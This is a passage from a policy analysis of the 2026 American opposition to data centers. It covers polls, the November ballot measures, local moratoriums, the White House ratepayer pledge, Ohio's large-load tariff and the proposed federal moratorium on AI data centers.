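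Most data centers keep diesel generators, which pollute the air but run only during tests and power failures. Gas turbines that supply a data center around the clock are a more serious problem. They emit nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, and Grist (2026) notes that on-site power sources tend to be dirtier than regular power stations. In Memphis, Elon Musk's company xAI installed as many as 35 turbines without air permits, on the grounds that temporary machines did not need them. The county later granted a permit for 15. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, traces much of the national movement against data centers to the Black-led groups in Memphis that challenged xAI over pollution and the lack of public oversight.

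Vance wants companies to build their own power plants so that other customers' bills do not rise, but if those plants burn gas next to the data center, the neighbors are exposed to the exhaust.

**Farmland.** The Harwood campus covers 160 acres and could grow to 900. Losing that much land permanently changes a small farming town and can put a farmer who rents the fields out of business. The threat to the nation's food supply is negligible. Two thousand data centers of 500 acres each would take a million acres, about 0.1% of American farmland.

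The best-supported fears are about particular places, such as a small town with a limited water supply or a street beside a data center's cooling fans. This supports letting local people decide, since they know these details better than Congress does. It is a weaker argument for refusing every data center, because many sites could be acceptable.

### What the polls measure

*Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 61% of Americans opposed new data centers in their area, up from 49% in the spring. Only 14% supported them, and 25% took neither side. Majorities of Democrats (69%), Republicans (54%) and independents (53%) were opposed. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,320 adult citizens from June 16 to July 19, 2026.

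An earlier Gallup survey, conducted March 2–18, found more opposition, with 71% against an AI data center in their area and 48% strongly against. Only 53% opposed a nuclear power plant nearby, and opposition to nuclear plants has never exceeded 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001.

Gallup found 71% opposition and Annenberg 49% in nearly the same weeks, and the answer choices explain most of the gap. Gallup's question offered no neutral answer (Gallup, 2026), while Annenberg let people say they neither supported nor opposed a data center. Among people who took a side, 70% were opposed in Annenberg's spring survey and 72% in Gallup's. By summer, the Annenberg figure had risen to 81%.

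A general turn against AI does not explain the growth in opposition to data centers. In Annenberg's surveys, the share of people expecting AI to harm the country stayed at about 40%, and support for more regulation did not change. People who used AI many times a month were much less pessimistic about it than people who never used it, but they opposed a local data center at nearly the same rate (60%, compared with 64% of nonusers). Matt Levendusky, a political scientist who works on the surveys, said in WHYY's *Opposition to data center construction is rising sharply, survey says* that opposition appears in places with and without an organized campaign.

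More Americans came to expect data centers to make daily life worse. *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports two Pew Research Center surveys, the second of 10,548 adults. Between January and August, the share who thought data centers were mostly bad for nearby residents' quality of life rose from 30% to 49%. The share who thought they were mostly bad for the environment rose from 39% to 54%, and for home energy costs from 38% to 50%. Far fewer thought they were mostly bad for local jobs (24%) or tax revenue (21%).

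These opinions may not be settled. CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) found that few Americans say they know a lot about data centers. That leaves room for persuasion, as supporters of construction hope, but people became more hostile during 2026 as the subject got more attention. After the election, Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* found that a majority still opposed construction in their area.

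### The votes of November 3

People who tell a pollster they oppose a hypothetical data center may not care much about it. The local ballot measures of November 3, 2026 are better evidence because many of them had legal force.

CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states, and the industry won only the one in Harwood. Ballotpedia, a nonprofit that tracks elections, reports the same total and breaks it down in *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). Voters approved 27 measures that limited data centers or expressed opposition to them, including five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. They also defeated 13 measures that favored data centers, seven of which were advisory. Voters in Wilmington, Ohio, rejected four rezonings on one ballot.

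Miklian counts 42 questions in eight states and finds no industry win at all. The main reason for the difference is that Miklian includes only questions specifically about data centers. Harwood's measure covered large developments of every kind, so it drops out, along with North Dakota. The other missing state is probably Wisconsin. Its only measure on Ballotpedia's list, in Janesville, required voters' approval for spending more than $450 million on a particular site, which happened to be the proposed location of a data center. Miklian's total is nevertheless higher because it has 29 restrictive questions, two more than Ballotpedia. The 13 measures in favor of data centers match exactly. (A third count, by the polling firm Redbud Consulting, has 45 measures and includes Harwood.)

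Harwood residents voted 325 to 105 against the extra reviews that Swartz's group had proposed, but the vote was not much of a win for the industry, because a resident could have disliked the data center and still voted no. *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the measure would not have affected the existing Applied Digital project, and that the mayor argued its requirements would burden a small city and could affect other businesses. According to *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (Minot Daily News, 2026), the measure's supporters said a campaign against it played a major role.

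Most of the 42 data center proposals on the ballot were proposals to restrict data centers, and those passed, so Miklian's statement in the abstract that "all 42 data center proposals" were rejected is misleading. Only six questions gave voters a binding vote on whether to permit a development or its terms, and four of those were the Wilmington rezonings.

Support for the restrictive side in these ballot measures ranged from 60.1% to 88.3%, with a median of 77.2%. In these towns, such large margins in a secret ballot largely overcome the objection, common among land-use researchers, that public hearings give too much influence to homeowners with time to attend them. The results are weaker evidence about the rest of the country, because more than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives, which presumably happen where opposition is already strong.

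A vote can also bind a town for a long time. Earlier in 2026, voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent ban after residents warned of noise, air pollution and higher electricity rates. The developer had already withdrawn in March. A leader of the campaign told Governing that future city councils could not overturn the ban even if developers paid to elect friendly candidates. The Data Center Coalition complained that the vote made the area look "closed for business". Many of the voters presumably intended that, but a later majority that changes its mind will need another election to lift the ban.

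### Both parties' voters, mostly one party's candidates

Miklian could match 38 of the 39 jurisdictions that voted on November 3 to their 2024 presidential results, and 29 of those 38 had voted for Trump. Support for the restrictive side was similar in two Ohio places with opposite national politics. It was 79.7% in Trenton, where Trump won 77.0% of the two-party vote, and 82.4% in Granville, where Kamala Harris won 64.7%.

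Republican officials tend to raise concerns about tax breaks and strain on the grid, while Democrats talk more about the environment and resource use, according to Data Center Watch research cited by Grist. Residents of Box Elder County, Utah, where Trump won nearly 80% of the vote, object to both the Stratos project's tax breaks and its effect on the shrinking Great Salt Lake.

Opposition among voters generally can fairly be called bipartisan, though the parties are not equally hostile to data centers. Charles Franklin, who runs the Marquette Law School poll in Wisconsin, told Pluribus News in *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise* that "data centers don't have a partisan friend". The party gap varies with the question, and was 12 points in Gallup's survey and 15 in Annenberg's. In a Politico poll, 53% of Harris voters but only 33% of Trump voters opposed a data center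 within three miles of home, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* (2026).

The best-known winners who ran on the issue in November were Democrats. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) lists several in Texas. James Talarico, who won a Senate seat, wants to end a sales tax exemption for data centers that may cost the state $3.3 billion. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect, had called on Governor Abbott to impose a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. Clayton Tucker, who promised to help communities fight data centers, became the first Democrat elected agriculture commissioner in 40 years.

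The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine, Keisha Lance Bottoms and Hannah Pingree, have called for a pause. Democrats won a third seat on Georgia's five-member utility commission, which gave them control of it. Abdul El-Sayed, Michigan's new senator-elect, made one of his last campaign stops in Ypsilanti Township, where residents are fighting a data center backed by the University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory. MPR News' *Data center backlash ousts incumbents in some Minnesota towns* (2026) reports that local incumbents there lost their seats because of the backlash. On the other side, a network of political committees funded by AI investors and executives spent millions and achieved little.

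These results are weak evidence about data centers. Democrats did well almost everywhere, with a net gain of 262 state legislative seats within two days of the vote, so many of these candidates would probably have won anyway. The ballot measures are much better evidence because voters could restrict a project without choosing a party.

The opposition could still become partisan. Alex Beauchamp of Food and Water Watch, an environmental group that campaigned for New York's moratorium, told Grist that the dispute reminds him of the early fight over fracking. Many Republicans objected to fracking at first. Then the industry and Republican officials presented the opposition as an environmentalist attack on jobs, and only five states now ban it. The same could happen to data centers if Democrats keep winning on the issue and Trump keeps defending construction.

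### Do local restrictions stop projects?

Miklian has made the most ambitious attempt to measure what local resistance achieves. The study combines an inventory of 2,191 data center projects with a list of 603 local restrictions, most of them moratoriums, that governments in 445 counties adopted between January 2017 and October 2026. They adopted 534 of the restrictions in 2026. The 445 counties are about 14% of all US counties, but the area closed to data centers is much smaller because many restrictions apply only within a single city or township.

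Of the adopting counties, 256 (57.5%) had no recorded data center project. Officials there seem to have acted in advance, perhaps after watching what happened elsewhere. Some had probably heard of plans that never reached a public list, since developers often keep early talks confidential. Nine counties adopted a restriction before their first project became public, five of them by two months or less. Where there was no project to block, a restriction has not yet prevented a data center from being built, though it leaves developers with fewer places to build.

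A project announcement also prompts restrictions. In a typical month, about 0.1% of counties adopt their first restriction. In the six months that begin with an announcement, the monthly chance rises by an estimated 1.76 percentage points. The effect mostly fades after that.

It is much less clear that the restrictions work. Miklian checked which of 898 projects with known announcement dates had started construction by October 2026. An "early restriction" here is one that any government in the county adopted within six months of the project's announcement.

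| Projects | Number | Construction started | Adjusted difference from projects without an early restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early restriction | 788 | 370 (47%) | (baseline) |
| Early restriction | 110 | 18 (16%) | 7.9 points lower |
| Early restriction, earlier protest on record | 71 | 17 (24%) | 1.4 points lower |
| Early restriction, no earlier protest on record | 39 | 1 (3%) | 20.2 points lower |

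Most of the raw gap between 47% and 16% reflects timing. Developers announced 86 of the 110 restricted projects in 2026, so those had at most ten months to break ground. When Miklian compares projects announced in the same month and adjusts for size, the gap shrinks by about three-quarters, to 7.9 points. The 95% interval runs from 16.8 points lower to 2.0 points higher, so the data are compatible with a substantial effect or with none.

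The cancellations do not establish whether local restrictions stop projects. Of the 110 projects, 24 were canceled, ten of them before the restriction, six in the same month, and eight afterward. Some of those eight might have failed anyway over financing or a grid connection.

Miklian expected restrictions to work best where residents had already organized, but found the opposite. This may be because residents organize once a developer files for permits, when a moratorium on new applications is too late to stop the project. Birmingham, Alabama, paused new applications for data centers of 20 MW or more in March 2026 but let two projects already seeking permits continue. Independence, Missouri, exempted a Nebius project that was already under review. A town that acts before anyone applies avoids this problem. But the most dramatic figure in the table is based on 39 projects, and "no earlier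 protest on record" may only mean that none of Miklian's four sources recorded one.

Miklian is more confident in the summary than these results justify, advising residents that they are more likely to succeed if they act within six months. The introduction adds that early restrictions halt construction more effectively than later ones. The published tables show that governments tend to adopt restrictions early, but they don't compare construction under early and late restrictions. Miklian also suggests in the abstract that access to local media triggers more successful resistance. But in the months after an announcement, 11 of 82 counties with documented news coverage adopted a restriction, compared with 10 of 82 counties without it.

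The claim that restrictions spread from county to county has a similar weakness. Miklian's abstract describes a "strong proximity spillover effect", meaning that one county's restriction makes its neighbors more likely to adopt one. Among neighboring counties where the same opposition group is active, the estimated monthly chance of a first restriction rises by 5.8 percentage points after a neighbor adopts one, with an interval of −1.2 to 12.7. That estimate is based on only five adoptions. For counties that share a group but not a border, the estimate is 1.4 points, and the interval also includes zero. The records of which groups were active where are doubtful too. When AI models checked a sample of 100 records against the cited sources, they found full support for the named group in seven and partial support in ten.

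Places probably learn from one another. Zweifel-Keegan describes activists who pass on what worked, and a national coalition reports more than 500 member organizations. But similar towns can also reach the same decision separately. In July 2026, Iowa Public Radio reported that Linn County had paused new data center applications, and seven weeks later the city of Waterloo, in another Iowa county, adopted a pause too. This looks like imitation, but Waterloo's residents also had their own grievance, because the city had promised a developer tax breaks and one-dollar land before they heard about it.

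## The case for making companies pay their own way

The Waterloo residents who complained about tax breaks and one-dollar land objected to the terms of the deal as well as to the data center itself. Many politicians think better terms would settle most such disputes. They would let construction continue if the companies paid its full cost and accepted outside oversight.

If a company pays for every cost it causes, economists argue, it will build only where a data center is worth more than the harm it does, so neither Congress nor township officials have to decide how many the country needs. The argument holds only if the company pays for all of those costs. A company that pays for its power lines but not for its noise, for example, will still build too close to houses.

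### Who holds this view

Governors of both parties support some version of making companies pay their own way. In July 2026, 23 governors, all Republicans, joined the White House's voluntary pledge on electricity costs. The Democrats Wes Moore of Maryland and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania had joined an earlier agreement with the White House, but NOTUS's *Trump Expands His Ratepayer Pledge With Republican Governors, Utilities* reports that their spokespeople said the two governors had not been invited to join this one. Maine's governor vetoed a statewide moratorium because it did not exempt a project with strong local support.

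Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues for the middle position. It says that pauses may quiet residents for a while but will not slow projects already under way, and that states should use any pause to collect data and write rules. Consumer advocates have also worked for such rules. The Ohio Consumers' Counsel, a state office that represents residential utility customers, helped negotiate Ohio's special electricity charges for data centers.

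The main disagreement within this camp is over compulsion. The White House relies on promises, while Brookings and most Senate Democrats want binding requirements.

### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

On March 4, 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. Some accounts list Anthropic instead of xAI, but the White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), lists xAI. The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) has five clauses.

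| Clause | What the companies promise | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| New power | To build, bring or buy the new generation they need and pay its full cost, using "new or otherwise additive power plants" | What counts as additive, and when the plants must be running |
| Grid upgrades | To pay for all new power delivery equipment their data centers require | How to divide the cost of equipment that also serves others |
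| Separate rates | To negotiate their own rates with utilities and states, and to pay for the power and equipment brought online for them even if they don't use it | The length of the contracts and the size of any guarantee |
| Local jobs | To hire locally and set up training programs | How many jobs |
| Reliability | To coordinate with grid operators and share backup generators during shortages "whenever possible" | Who decides what is possible |

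The clause on new power is the most ambitious. A data center that buys electricity from an existing plant competes with everyone else for it and can push up the price, while a new plant adds supply. But the law firm Perkins Coie points out in *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection* that a contract with a plant already under construction might satisfy the pledge. If that plant was going to be built anyway, the contract adds no supply. A data center that opens years before its power plant will also draw on existing supply in the meantime. The pledge doesn't cover indirect effects either, such as higher prices for natural gas, copper and gas turbines.

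The pledge is a weak promise because it names nobody to check whether the companies comply, requires no reports and sets no penalty. The White House's accompanying *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* uses stronger language. It declares that the companies "guarantee" that data centers' energy needs will not increase household electricity costs, and makes the pledge national policy. But it gives households no way to claim compensation under the guarantee if their bills go up. Perkins Coie concludes that the main means of enforcement are reputation and political pressure. Those work only if the public can find out about a breach, which is difficult when utilities and their largest customers keep contract terms confidential.

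Developers can also free ride on the pledge. If the signatories' payments make the public less hostile to data centers, developers that never signed benefit too, and they can still look for cheaper terms. Perkins Coie expects regulators to use the pledge as a benchmark for non-signatories, which would reduce this advantage. The White House recruited more signatories on July 23, including 55 utilities, 106 electric cooperatives and 28 data center developers by NOTUS's count. The utilities matter most because they write contracts for every data center they serve, whether or not its owner has signed.

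The governors who joined that day have power over the outcome, but they promised little. The signed copy of the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) commits them to carry out its principles "to the greatest extent possible in our respective positions". Jeff Dennis, who directs the Electricity Customer Alliance, told NOTUS that their support would still help, since states and utilities can make the pledge enforceable. He thought the clause on new power would be the hardest to carry out, because utilities disagree about whether customers may buy their own on the market.

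### Have the companies kept the promise?

The administration's evidence is a list of deals in the White House's *President Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers* (2026). In Indiana, the utility NiSource's arrangements with Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, should return at least $1.4 billion to customers over 15 years. In Mississippi, the utility Entergy expects about $2 billion in customer benefits from an agreement with Amazon. Meta is paying the full cost of connecting its data center in Richland Parish, Louisiana.

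These deals may be good for customers, but they are poor evidence that the pledge changed anything. The list gives no dates, and it includes DTE's agreement with Oracle in Michigan, which state regulators approved eleven weeks before Oracle signed the pledge. Most of the savings are forecasts, and connecting a data center costs much less than building the power plants to run it. The White House also says the pledge "covers" 80% of the power delivered to American homes and businesses, but that figure seems to measure how much electricity the participating utilities deliver, not how much of their own cost data centers pay. By early December 2026 no independent audit seems to have appeared, and Boak and Daly (2026), in *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills*, found it unclear whether consumers would see real savings.

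SB Energy, a developer that was not one of the original seven signatories, later made a more specific commitment. According to AEP (2026), it will pay for $4.2 billion of new transmission lines to serve a planned 10 GW campus on the site of a former uranium plant in Piketon, Ohio. The investment still needed approval when AEP announced it.

The signatories' record before the pledge gives some reason for doubt. When Ohio was deciding how to charge data centers, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the Meta subsidiary Sidecat backed a rival to the settlement that the state's utility commission eventually adopted (PUCO 2025). A company can sincerely promise to pay its full cost and still fight over how to calculate it, so supporters of binding rules prefer to have the terms written into a tariff.

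### How a large-load tariff works

An electricity tariff is a published schedule of charges and conditions for all customers of a given kind. A large-load tariff covers very large customers, and its main purpose is to deal with uncertainty about how much power they will use. A utility may spend hundreds of millions of dollars on lines and substations for a data center that then uses half the expected power, closes early or never opens. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) explains that the utility may then recover the money from its other customers if regulators agree. Those customers' bills then rise even if they use no more electricity.

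AEP Ohio, the state's largest utility, stopped signing up new data centers in March 2023 while it studied how to serve them. Its *Data Center Tariff* took effect on July 23, 2025, and regulators ordered the utility to lift the freeze. The tariff applies to new data centers, and to expansions, of more than 25 MW.

A developer that wants 200 MW from AEP Ohio must control a specific site and pay a $100,000 fee for a study of how to connect it. If the developer signs a contract and then cancels, or delays by more than a year, it must reimburse the utility for everything spent on construction. Once power flows, the developer has up to four years to increase its use. It can reserve as little as 100 MW in the first year but must reserve at least 180 MW in the fourth. The contract then runs for eight more years.

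Large customers' bills depend partly on their highest power draw each month, because the utility has to size its equipment for that peak. Under the tariff, the developer must pay as if its peak were at least 170 MW, or 85% of its reserved capacity, even if it never draws more than 50 MW. The earlier minimum was 65%, according to Vorys' *Public Utilities Commission of Ohio Authorizes Tariff*. Smaller data centers have a somewhat lower minimum.

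The developer must also post collateral worth half of its minimum charges for the whole contract, unless it has strong credit ratings and a lot of cash. This protects other customers if the developer goes bankrupt. The rule will rarely burden the richest technology companies, but it could seriously burden a small developer without a well-known co-signer.

Leaving early saves a customer very little. A customer can leave by paying an exit fee of three years' minimum charges, but only after five full years following the buildup period. An eight-year term then has three years left, so the fee is about what the customer would have owed by staying and using almost no electricity.

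The tariff leaves a large gap because it doesn't cover the price of power itself. AEP Ohio delivers electricity but doesn't own the power plants, so the tariff mainly protects other customers from paying for unused wires. In August 2026 the state commission closed part of the gap with an order covering data centers that leave their own supplier and return to the utility's default service. They must give 180 days' notice, and AEP Ohio must buy their power separately and charge them its full cost (PUCO 2026). The commission's chair linked the order to the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which suggests that regulators find the pledge useful. But other customers' bills can still rise under a tariff. In April, the same decision that added a new minimum charge for data centers also let AEP Ohio collect $11 million more for local distribution. The Consumers' Counsel expected customers to pay higher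 rates as a result, according to WYSU's *State utilities commission approves AEP Ohio rate changes* (2026).

### What happened to the requests for power

Before the tariff, about 50 customers had asked AEP Ohio for a total of 30 GW, as E&E News' *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs* reports. When the utility began charging for studies, developers paid for studies covering only 13 GW, at 36 sites. By February 2026 they had signed contracts for 5.6 GW, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further*.

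AEP Ohio says that the tariff filtered out speculative projects. This explanation is convincing for the drop from 30 to 13 GW. Asking a utility for power used to cost little, which gave developers a reason to make the same request in several places. A $100,000 fee is trivial for a data center that will cost billions, so a developer unwilling to pay it, or without a site, was probably not close to building. The drop from 13 to 5.6 GW is harder to interpret. It came when developers saw the full financial terms, and some of them may have had real projects that they postponed or took to another state.

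The Ohio Manufacturers' Association disputes the starting figure of 30 GW. Its president, Ryan Augsburger, is cited in Evans's *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* as saying that AEP never used that figure as a planning forecast and had not changed what it tells PJM about future demand. If he is right, the tariff has shortened the utility's waiting list without lowering what customers pay toward power plants, because PJM uses such forecasts to decide how much capacity to buy.

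The tariff also came late. AEP Ohio signed contracts for 12.2 GW of data centers before the tariff took effect, and it exempted existing customers from the new terms, so about two-thirds of the nearly 18 GW under contract is on easier terms. The utility expects to serve that total by 2035. By comparison, peak demand from all its customers combined has been 8 to 10.5 GW in recent years.

Other states have adopted similar rules. Regulators in Indiana, Kentucky and West Virginia have approved large-load tariffs for AEP's utilities there, according to Utility Dive, so a developer cannot avoid terms like Ohio's just by building in the nearest neighboring state. *Ratepayer Protection Act Remarks* (2026), from Rep. Castor's office, lists other approaches. Minnesota makes data centers pay into a fund for energy conservation and home weatherization, and Kansas rewards them for cutting their electricity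 use when demand is highest.

### The Ratepayer Protection Act

In 2026 Congress tried to extend such rules nationwide. Representatives Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, sponsored the Ratepayer Protection Act, H.R. 9340. A House committee approved it 52–0 in July, and the full House passed it 417–3 on September 16, as Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026) reports.

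The committee's version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9340* (2026), sets a federal standard for new data center customers of 100 MW or more. Their rates should recover the "full, incremental cost" of any power plant, transmission line or local equipment the utility needs to serve them, and should do so even if those customers leave. The customers should also provide financial guarantees before the utility starts work.

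States could reject this standard, however. The bill amends a 1978 law that requires state regulators to consider certain policies. Regulators would have one year to begin considering the standard and two years to decide. The committee's version also exempts any state that has already held a proceeding on a comparable standard or whose legislature has voted on one, even if the state rejected it.

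This explains both the huge majority in the House and the trouble in the Senate. On September 17 Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, the senior Democrat on the energy committee, blocked an attempt to pass the bill without a recorded vote. He objected that it did not go far enough, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill*. On September 30 a motion to take up the bill failed 57–43, three votes short of the 60 it needed. Four Democrats voted for the motion. Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026) quotes Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, calling the bill "toothless", while John Thune, the Republican leader, accused Democrats of wanting to deny his party a win in an election year. The Senate does not appear to have returned to the bill since.

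Both leaders had a point. The bill would not have required any company to pay anything, but it would have made regulators in the slower states hold a proceeding. Analysts at ClearView Energy Partners thought the bill would "largely reinforce" a change that states were already making, according to *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (Howland, 2026).

Heinrich's alternative, the GRID Savings Act, would require large customers to finance the grid equipment they need in return for reliable transmission service. E&E News' *Heinrich releases data center energy plan* reports that he would make it a top priority if he became committee chair. Stricter rules also have some Republican support. In February, Republican Josh Hawley of Missouri joined Democrat Richard Blumenthal in proposing a guarantee that data centers would not raise consumers' rates, according to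 Axios' *Senate data-center costs bill ignites debate over consequences* (2026).

### Community benefit agreements

Brookings recommends community benefit agreements to address noise, water and farmland, which an electricity tariff does not cover. In these contracts, a developer promises a community payments, jobs or limits on operations, usually in exchange for local support. The developer may sign with a local government, a coalition of residents' groups, or both.

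Saline Township's settlement contains many of the terms such an agreement might include, but the township accepted them under threat of a lawsuit. A community that can refuse a project has much more leverage to ask for good terms. People who want companies to pay therefore have a reason to defend a town's right to refuse a project, even if they hope the town will accept it.

Bargaining well also requires information. Brookings notes that researchers' estimates of data centers' effects vary greatly because companies keep the relevant figures private, so it wants reporting or auditing requirements. A town that signs a week or two after hearing of a project will struggle to know what to ask for. The agreement also needs a measurable limit and someone entitled to sue if the company exceeds it, or it will have the same weakness as the White House pledge.

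### Costs that are hard to trace, and harms that are hard to repair

Even a strict rule has to define "full cost". BTW Media raises the problem of equipment that serves both a data center and other customers. Suppose a utility builds a $100 million line that can carry 1,000 MW, and a data center takes 600 MW. Nearby towns will use the rest, and without the data center they would soon have needed their own $50 million line. The data center's fair share could be $100 million, because the utility would not have built this line without it. It could also be $60 million, in proportion to its use, or $50 million, the extra cost beyond what the towns needed. Regulators can defend any of these figures. Higher wholesale prices are even harder to assign because they result from everyone's demand at once, and whether data centers have raised household bills is disputed.

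A rough rule can still be much better than none. Faivre and Cen suggest complementing it with taxes, because a state can tax a data center's electricity without working out who made each substation necessary, and can use the money to lower bills or improve the grid. A tax on electricity used would encourage efficiency, while a tax on reserved capacity would encourage companies to predict their demand accurately. Virginia's legislature has approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centers' electricity use. However, companies may move to wherever the tax is lowest.

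Supporters of fast construction worry more about delay than about cost. The cost should not stop many projects. SB Energy's transmission lines will cost about $0.4 billion per gigawatt, roughly 1% of Epoch AI's estimate of what a gigawatt of data center costs. In Ohio, the tariff ended a delay by letting AEP Ohio connect data centers again after more than two years. A requirement to bring new power plants could cause delay, since plants take years to build. Companies in a hurry may respond by putting gas turbines beside the data center, as the developer Crusoe is doing for a 900 MW campus in Abilene, Texas. The White House counts that campus as a success for the pledge, although residents of Memphis fought turbines of this kind.

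Other industries object that such rules single out one kind of customer. The Ohio manufacturers appealed the AEP tariff to the state supreme court and asked which business would be "next on the utility's chopping block". But in Congress, steelmakers dropped their objections to the Ratepayer Protection Act once the committee narrowed it to data centers. There is a reasonable case for treating data centers differently, because few other customers ask for so much power so quickly, with so much doubt about whether they will use it.

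Residents' more basic objection is that they never offered to sell. Payment can replace a fire engine or a well, but it can't restore a farming town's fields, and a person kept awake by noise may not regard a lower tax bill as compensation. Limits on noise and siting would help many of these people. Relatively few of the opponents in Gallup's survey named energy use as a reason, so even free electricity for the whole county might not win over the rest. Payment does even less for people who fear what the computers inside will do, because covering a data center's full power bill would not reduce any danger from advanced AI.

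## The case for pausing construction to gain control of AI

People who fear what AI will do want to stop data center construction because voters can influence few other parts of the AI business. Companies can mostly train and release a model without a permit, and nobody holds a public hearing about it. To build a data center, though, they need zoning approval, a power contract and sometimes a wetlands permit. In Democracy Now!'s *Astra Taylor on AI Data Center Resistance*, Taylor, a writer and organizer, calls data centers "local chokepoints" where ordinary people can push back against the industry. On this view, governments should withhold permission to build until the companies accept rules for AI itself.

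The demand for a pause to gain control of AI depends little on where data centers are built, because a model trained in an empty desert is as dangerous, and as likely to replace an office worker, as one trained in Saline Township.

### Four motives for a pause

Some supporters fear that AI could cause a catastrophe. They often cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, who puts the chance that AI will "wipe us out" at 10 to 20 percent. A pause would give researchers more time to make AI safe and governments more time to regulate it.

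Others worry mainly about work and inequality. In a February 2026 statement, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office said that AI would eliminate tens of millions of jobs and that environmental damage was not the only reason for a moratorium.

A third group objects to the companies' power. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) describes data centers as a stand-in for the question of whether democratic institutions or a few executives will control AI. Leading the Future, a political committee whose backers include OpenAI's president, started with $140 million to support industry-friendly candidates.

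The climate movement was early to call for a pause. Food & Water Watch first called for a national moratorium in October 2025, and its policy director told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that people mostly dismissed the idea "out of hand". The group later advised Sanders's office on his bill.

These motives overlap, but people who hold them would end a pause under different conditions. A solar-powered data center would satisfy many climate campaigners but would not reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. Federal safety testing of AI models might reassure people who share Hinton's fears, but office workers could still lose their jobs to models that passed the tests.

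### Why a town cannot do this alone

In *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argues that data centers affect people well beyond the towns that host them, and that the federal government can deal with this effectively. It says a data center in one town can raise electricity bills across a utility's whole service area, and that developers sometimes respond to a local ban by moving to a neighboring district with weaker protections. It cites a project that met resistance in Memphis and moved across the state line into Mississippi, where it affects the same people's air and water.

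An example with made-up numbers shows why AI Now calls this a collective action problem. Suppose a data center could go in either of two neighboring towns, where it would pay the host $10 million a year in taxes and cause each town $8 million a year in harm. The host would gain $2 million and its neighbor would lose $8 million, for a combined loss of $6 million. A town that refuses the data center risks losing $8 million if the other accepts it, so each has a reason to accept even though together they would be better off without it.

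The argument is sound where harm crosses borders, as with air pollution and shared electricity costs. It doesn't apply to noise, because a town that refuses a noisy data center escapes the noise. One project near Memphis is not enough evidence to tell how often developers move to a neighboring jurisdiction.

AI Now wants a time-limited moratorium to give towns, states and utility commissions time to write their own rules. It also wants the law to let states and towns set stricter rules than the federal government. The federal government could then stop data centers but not force one on a town. Supporters of construction could reverse this reasoning and ask the federal government to overrule local refusals.

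### What the Moratorium Act would do

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, introduced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act on March 25, 2026. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced it with him and introduced the House version on June 24. Unlike many of that year's state proposals, the bill addresses AI safety as well as data centers' effects on communities and the environment (Mother Jones, 2026).

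The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* opens with several pages of warnings from executives and scientists. Among them are Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who both said in 2026 that they would favor slowing down or pausing if others did too. A law that bound every American company would meet part of that condition, but it would not bind Chinese companies.

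The bill covers any site that meets either of two tests. The first is that the owner uses the site to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. The second is that the site can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or equipment that delivers at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack, well above what ordinary servers need. The second test does not depend on AI use, so it would also cover a large liquid-cooled supercomputer for physics research.

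The ban would stop builders from starting or continuing work on a covered site, including half-finished projects. Data centers already running could stay open, but their owners could not upgrade them. The bill doesn't define upgrading, and it counts server racks as part of a data center, so a court might decide that replacing old chips with faster ones is an upgrade. The ban would then be much stricter than a ban on new buildings.

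Construction could resume only after Congress passed one or more laws to "ensure" all of the following:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release, so that they are safe and effective and do not threaten workers' well-being, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
- Workers benefit from AI, through policies that prevent it from displacing jobs and that share the companies' wealth with the public.
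- New data centers do not raise consumers' bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment.
- The communities a data center would affect have the power to approve or reject it.
- New data centers receive no government subsidy and create union jobs.

One of those laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium, which has no expiry date. AI Now cites the bill as a strong example, even though it wants a time limit.

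The first two conditions concern AI itself and are much harder to meet than the last three, which residents and ratepayers already demand. Congress could set up an agency to approve AI models, as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, but nobody knows how to ensure that AI displaces no jobs. If companies think they can never meet the conditions, they will spend their money on getting the law repealed.

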